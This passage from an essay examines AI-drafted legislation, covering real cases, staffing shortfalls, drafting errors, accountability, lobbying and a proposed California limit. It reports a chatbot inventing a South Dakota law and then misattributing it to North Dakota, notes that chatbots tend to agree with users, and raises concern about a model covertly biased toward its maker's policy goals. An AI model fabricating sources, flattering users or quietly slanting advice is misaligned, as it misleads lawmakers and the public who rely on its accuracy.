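S.31 never became law, but two other texts ChatGPT helped write soon did. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written for councilman Ramiro Rosário. He told his 35 colleagues only after it had taken effect, as Jeantet and Savarese reported in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (2023). In 2024 Arizona passed a law that lets people go to court over deepfakes, or digital impersonations. Its sponsor, Republican state representative Alexander Kolodin, used ChatGPT to write the definition of a deepfake and said several human lawyers reviewed it, according to KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024). Companies now sell drafting tools to legislatures. Propylon's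 *AI in Legislative Work* describes one that writes first drafts of ceremonial and procedural resolutions, and FiscalNote, a policy-tracking company, sells a platform that helps draft bills and forecasts whether they will pass.

### Help for lawmakers with few staff

In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025), a data scientist and a security technologist, argue that a single AI tool could help a legislator's office about as much as several extra employees, at far lower cost. They note that many legislators have little help with drafting, and that some of it comes from lobbyists, who do the work for free because it serves their clients. They cite research on state bills which found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills.

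Congress has a similar problem. Noveck (2025) testified to a House committee that committee staffs were about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that the research and budget agencies Congress relies on had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, works without an office or paid staff. She told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that she uses language models to summarize bills, suggest revisions and compare other states' laws. Through one such comparison, she found a California law on data held by the state. She asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about it and then introduced a bill based on it. In South Dakota, state senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI summaries to work out where to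 look, according to Hult (2026) in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*.

Both examples are persuasive, but only about research. The claim that AI would make legislators less dependent on lobbyists is harder to support. The research on borrowed text shows that understaffed offices look for help, but not that they would stop accepting it from lobbyists once they had a chatbot. Lobbyists also offer industry knowledge and sometimes campaign money, and they can use the same chatbots.

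### Speed and consistency

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that a language model could speed up "going from a blank page to having something on a page." Sanders and Schneier think speed matters most when a new party takes power and wants to rewrite many laws at once. They admit that this could produce unstable policy as easily as responsive policy.

AI can produce a first draft quickly, but correcting that draft can slow the bill down. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs the nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into bill text. According to a person who has advised the office, it now spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would need to write the same text from scratch. Politico reported this in August 2026, and The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarizes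 the story.

That is one anonymous person's estimate, and the office's published figures are less dramatic. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) reported that requests rose 72 percent in the first 60 days of the current Congress compared with the same period in the previous one. Over the first 13 months, the rise was only 5.7 percent. If AI is overwhelming the office, it is mostly by making each request take longer. But Burke, who heads the office, told Congress in March 2026 that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload."

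AI could catch inconsistencies that a person could easily miss. Sanders and Schneier give the example of an insurance bill that repeatedly lists the same types of disaster but leaves one out in one place. They also note that in 2015, four badly chosen words in the Affordable Care Act put health coverage for more than 7 million Americans at risk.

Chatbots also make this kind of mistake. Wade Ballou, who ran the House office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI will miss the differences among a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. Someone else who works with the office described a definition of "state" that covered only the 50 states, which could shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal program. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, told Hult that a chatbot had cited a nonexistent South Dakota law. When he objected, it apologized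 and said the law was from North Dakota, which had no such law either.

These complaints are about using AI to write laws, while Sanders and Schneier's example is about using it to check them. Checking is less risky, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time, whereas a false citation that nobody notices can become law. The House already has a checking tool, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. General-purpose models have done worse at some legislative tasks. When the Congressional Research Service tested AI on bill summaries, less than 3 percent met its standards, according to FedScoop (2026). But its director was asking for money to buy more specialized models, so the result may reflect the limits of the models it had more than the limits of AI.

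### Accountability and overconfidence

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs the consultancy Good Tech Advisory, objects that nobody can hold an AI model to account, "because it can't explain why it put those words in those sentences." She told McQue that the public also can't question how or why lawmakers used these tools.

The usual reply is that voters can hold the legislator to account instead of the model. Norma Torres, a member of the House committee that oversees the chamber's operations, said that responsibility for a bill rests with members and their staff and "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot." The principle is right, but it works only if the legislator can explain the text. If ChatGPT picked the one-billion-parameter threshold in S.31, Finegold might not have been able to tell a company why it wasn't ten billion.

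Rosário could at least explain his ordinance. He asked ChatGPT only for a law to stop the city from charging owners for replacing stolen water meters. ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline for replacing the meter and a waiver of water bills if the city missed it, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*. He liked the waiver and kept it "even though it wasn't mine," according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Legislators say much the same about ideas from their staff. His colleagues also had the full text, though they didn't know they might want to read it more carefully than usual.

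Overconfidence is a more practical problem. Coglianese thinks policymakers may be "seduced" by polished answers that don't show enough uncertainty. Priestley adds that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and that legislators are often already looking for support for a bill. Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative, told Hult he guards against bad answers by asking a question ten times and trusting the result if nine answers are similar. This would catch random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

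Some people who use AI to draft legislative text don't check its output at all. In 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a garbled amendment summary, including the words "Claude responded," into the public record, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). House guidance lets AI help write a bill but not finalize one. Most of the staff interviewed for the article didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House had enforced them.

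Coglianese also doubts that language models can supply policy judgment, since they are "basically" predicting a sensible next word. This is a weak argument, because how a model produces text doesn't determine how good its analysis is. He made a better argument in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), where he warned that legislators who rely too much on AI may stop thinking problems through for themselves. That risk will remain as the models improve, and it may grow.

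### Conformity and lost skill

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that language models learn from existing laws. He told McQue that a lawmaker who wants to break with past practice may save a little time with one, but "at the cost of conformity to what we've done in the past."

Legislators conform a good deal without AI. Rosário said that councilors often find a similar law from another city and copy the wording, and that ChatGPT does the same thing in its own way. Roe said, "I think it's safe to say there are no original ideas." Some conformity is also useful, since courts have to read a new law alongside the old ones. S.31 complicates both sides' arguments. Several of its operating standards were as generic as Calo would predict, which is what Andrew Sellars meant by "vapid." But ChatGPT's output didn't follow the format of the Massachusetts General Laws,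 as the staff needed it to.

Calo's other concern is "de-skilling," in which lawmakers never learn to write laws because a machine does it for them. Priestley worries about the same thing among lawyers and calls replacing entry-level attorneys "very cannibalistic." Burke's account of the House drafting office gives this concern some support. The office teaches congressional staff to understand legislation mainly by drafting with them, so an aide who brings in a finished text from a chatbot misses that training.

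However, AI isn't to blame for most of the skill that Congress has already lost. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) traces the decline back decades. Ward Hussey, the main House tax drafter for much of the postwar period, used to question staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before he started drafting. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require bill text before its working sessions, so staff could write the text before thinking through the policy. Using a chatbot to go straight from an idea to a bill skips Hussey's questions. But the post also suggests that lawmakers could recover some of that questioning by using AI iteratively, as one tool among several. Finegold's staff did go back and forth with ChatGPT, but by their own account they did so to get their requirements into the draft,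 not to test whether the requirements were any good.

### Lobbyists and AI companies

In 2023 Sanders and Schneier were more worried about lobbyists using AI. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* discusses microlegislation, small changes to legal text that benefit a particular interest and are hard to notice. The political scientist Amy McKay, who coined the term, studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act and the positions of 866 lobbying groups. She found cases where lobbyists' comments went directly into amendments. Campaign contributions to senators on the committee made those amendments more likely to pass.

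Sanders and Schneier imagine a system that drafts and promotes amendments for a lobbying client in three steps. A language model writes a huge number of small amendments and predicts whether a reader would notice what each one does. An economic model then estimates how much each would be worth to the client. Finally, a model of the legislature identifies whom to persuade, and how. A team of lobbyists can need days or weeks to do this for one client, but software could do it cheaply for every bill in every state. People would still have to supply the access and the money, so the system would mainly benefit interests that already have both.

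They called the full system theoretical, and Priestley knew of no case in which a lobbyist's AI-written text had slipped into a bill without legal review. But the House has a route for such text, a "formatting only" track that Burke's office created to save its lawyers' time. On this track, clients can have their own text put into the right form without legal review. The track isn't specific to AI, but it is well suited to someone with a finished chatbot draft.

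The remedies in Schneier on Security aren't specific to AI either. They include narrower bills, more time between amendments and votes, and prompt disclosure of lobbyists' requests. This makes sense, because the worst example in the piece didn't involve AI. According to the piece, a 2013 Massachusetts bill to protect students' data was introduced at the request of Microsoft lobbyists who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. A label disclosing the use of drafting software would not have revealed the lobbyists' role to legislators.

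Priestley considers it a serious risk that an AI company could shape its model's output to suit its policy goals. She was surprised when a model she asked about the harms of AI gave her evidence that AI is risky. Her test is reassuring only about crude bias, however. A legislator would notice if a chatbot denied all risk, but probably not if it suggested a slightly narrower definition in a bill.

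Sanders and Schneier reply that lobbyists already steer policy for their clients, so the risks of AI-written law are "not dramatically different from what we endure today." But a legislator usually knows whom a lobbyist works for and can discount the advice. A bias in a popular model would be harder to see and could affect hundreds of offices at once.

### How much human review helps

Defenders of AI drafting often compare it with what legislatures do now. Staff write much of the text, and lawmakers sometimes adopt lobbyists' proposals with few or no changes. "A lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns," Calo told McQue, "and so AI might be an improvement on some of them." Senior staff, and eventually the members, then vet the drafts. In South Dakota, the legal staff of McCullough's council review every bill before it can go on the session's list.

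Review did catch a mistake in Porto Alegre. The council's drafting section warned Rosário that his text was incomplete, because ChatGPT had run into a length limit, and he went back to the chatbot for the rest. (This fits his statement to Jeantet and Savarese that he didn't change anything, if he meant that he made no edits of his own.)

How much reviewers catch depends on how much time they have. In the two years of the previous Congress, the House office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. It had 68 attorneys by the second year, which works out to roughly 450 bills and 300 amendments each. Politico reported that no bill either chamber had voted on had turned out to be entirely AI-written. But people who draft with AI tend not to talk about it, so some may have gone unnoticed.

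### What disclosure and editing did for S.31

Finegold told Jeantet and Savarese in November 2023 that lawmakers should be free to write bills with ChatGPT "as long as it's clear" that they have done so. S.31 met that standard with its title, which gave every reader reason to check the text. Its disclaimer clause made people responsible for the errors, which answered Firth-Butterfield's objection. Finegold's staff dealt with the format problem when they edited the bill, and they added policies he wanted, such as the attorney general's role.

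The disclosure didn't identify which words came from ChatGPT, so nobody outside the office could check whether OpenAI's product had softened a rule for OpenAI. The consent requirement suggests that it hadn't, since few rules would have been worse for the company, but publishing the prompts and first draft, as Ted Lieu did for his resolution, would have been better evidence. Editing also left the generic standards in place and didn't define a violation. There is no sign of microlegislation in S.31, but a notice about ChatGPT couldn't reveal it, because the notice doesn't name the people who asked for the text.

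Disclosing the use of AI can also lose a lawmaker votes or respect. Rosário said that if he had revealed ChatGPT's role earlier, his proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote." In 2026 the digital rights group Fight for the Future used the suspicion of AI authorship as an insult. In its petition *Ask Governor Maura Healey*, the group asked whether the Massachusetts governor had used ChatGPT to write her social media bill, which it called "a lot like the type of bill ChatGPT would write for you." The petition isn't evidence that she did. Its serious complaints were that the bill was unconstitutional and would harm young and undocumented people, and these don't depend on how the bill was written.

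### A proposed limit in California

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, wants to go beyond disclosure. She planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking and invalidate any law made that way. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," she told NPR. Lawmakers could still use AI for research and to compile, compare and summarize laws, and the amendment wouldn't completely ban drafting with AI. It needs two-thirds majorities in both chambers and then voter approval.

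Krell did not explain how anyone would establish a breach. Calo objects that a rule against using AI has to say precisely what it forbids, and to whom. ChatGPT came up with the waiver of water bills in Rosário's ordinance, for example, but Rosário read it and kept it, and the council voted for it. If their approval counts as a human decision, the amendment would prohibit almost nothing, because legislators vote on every law. If it doesn't count, one suggestion from a chatbot could invalidate a law that everyone involved supported.

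Under either reading, it would be hard to prove that a lawmaker had used AI. Sanders and Schneier expect that nobody will be able to detect AI in text that people have revised, so the best evidence would often be the sponsor's admission. A lawmaker who disclosed a chatbot's role in a bill's title, as Finegold did, would give opponents a reason to challenge the bill in court, while one who didn't disclose it would probably avoid such a challenge.
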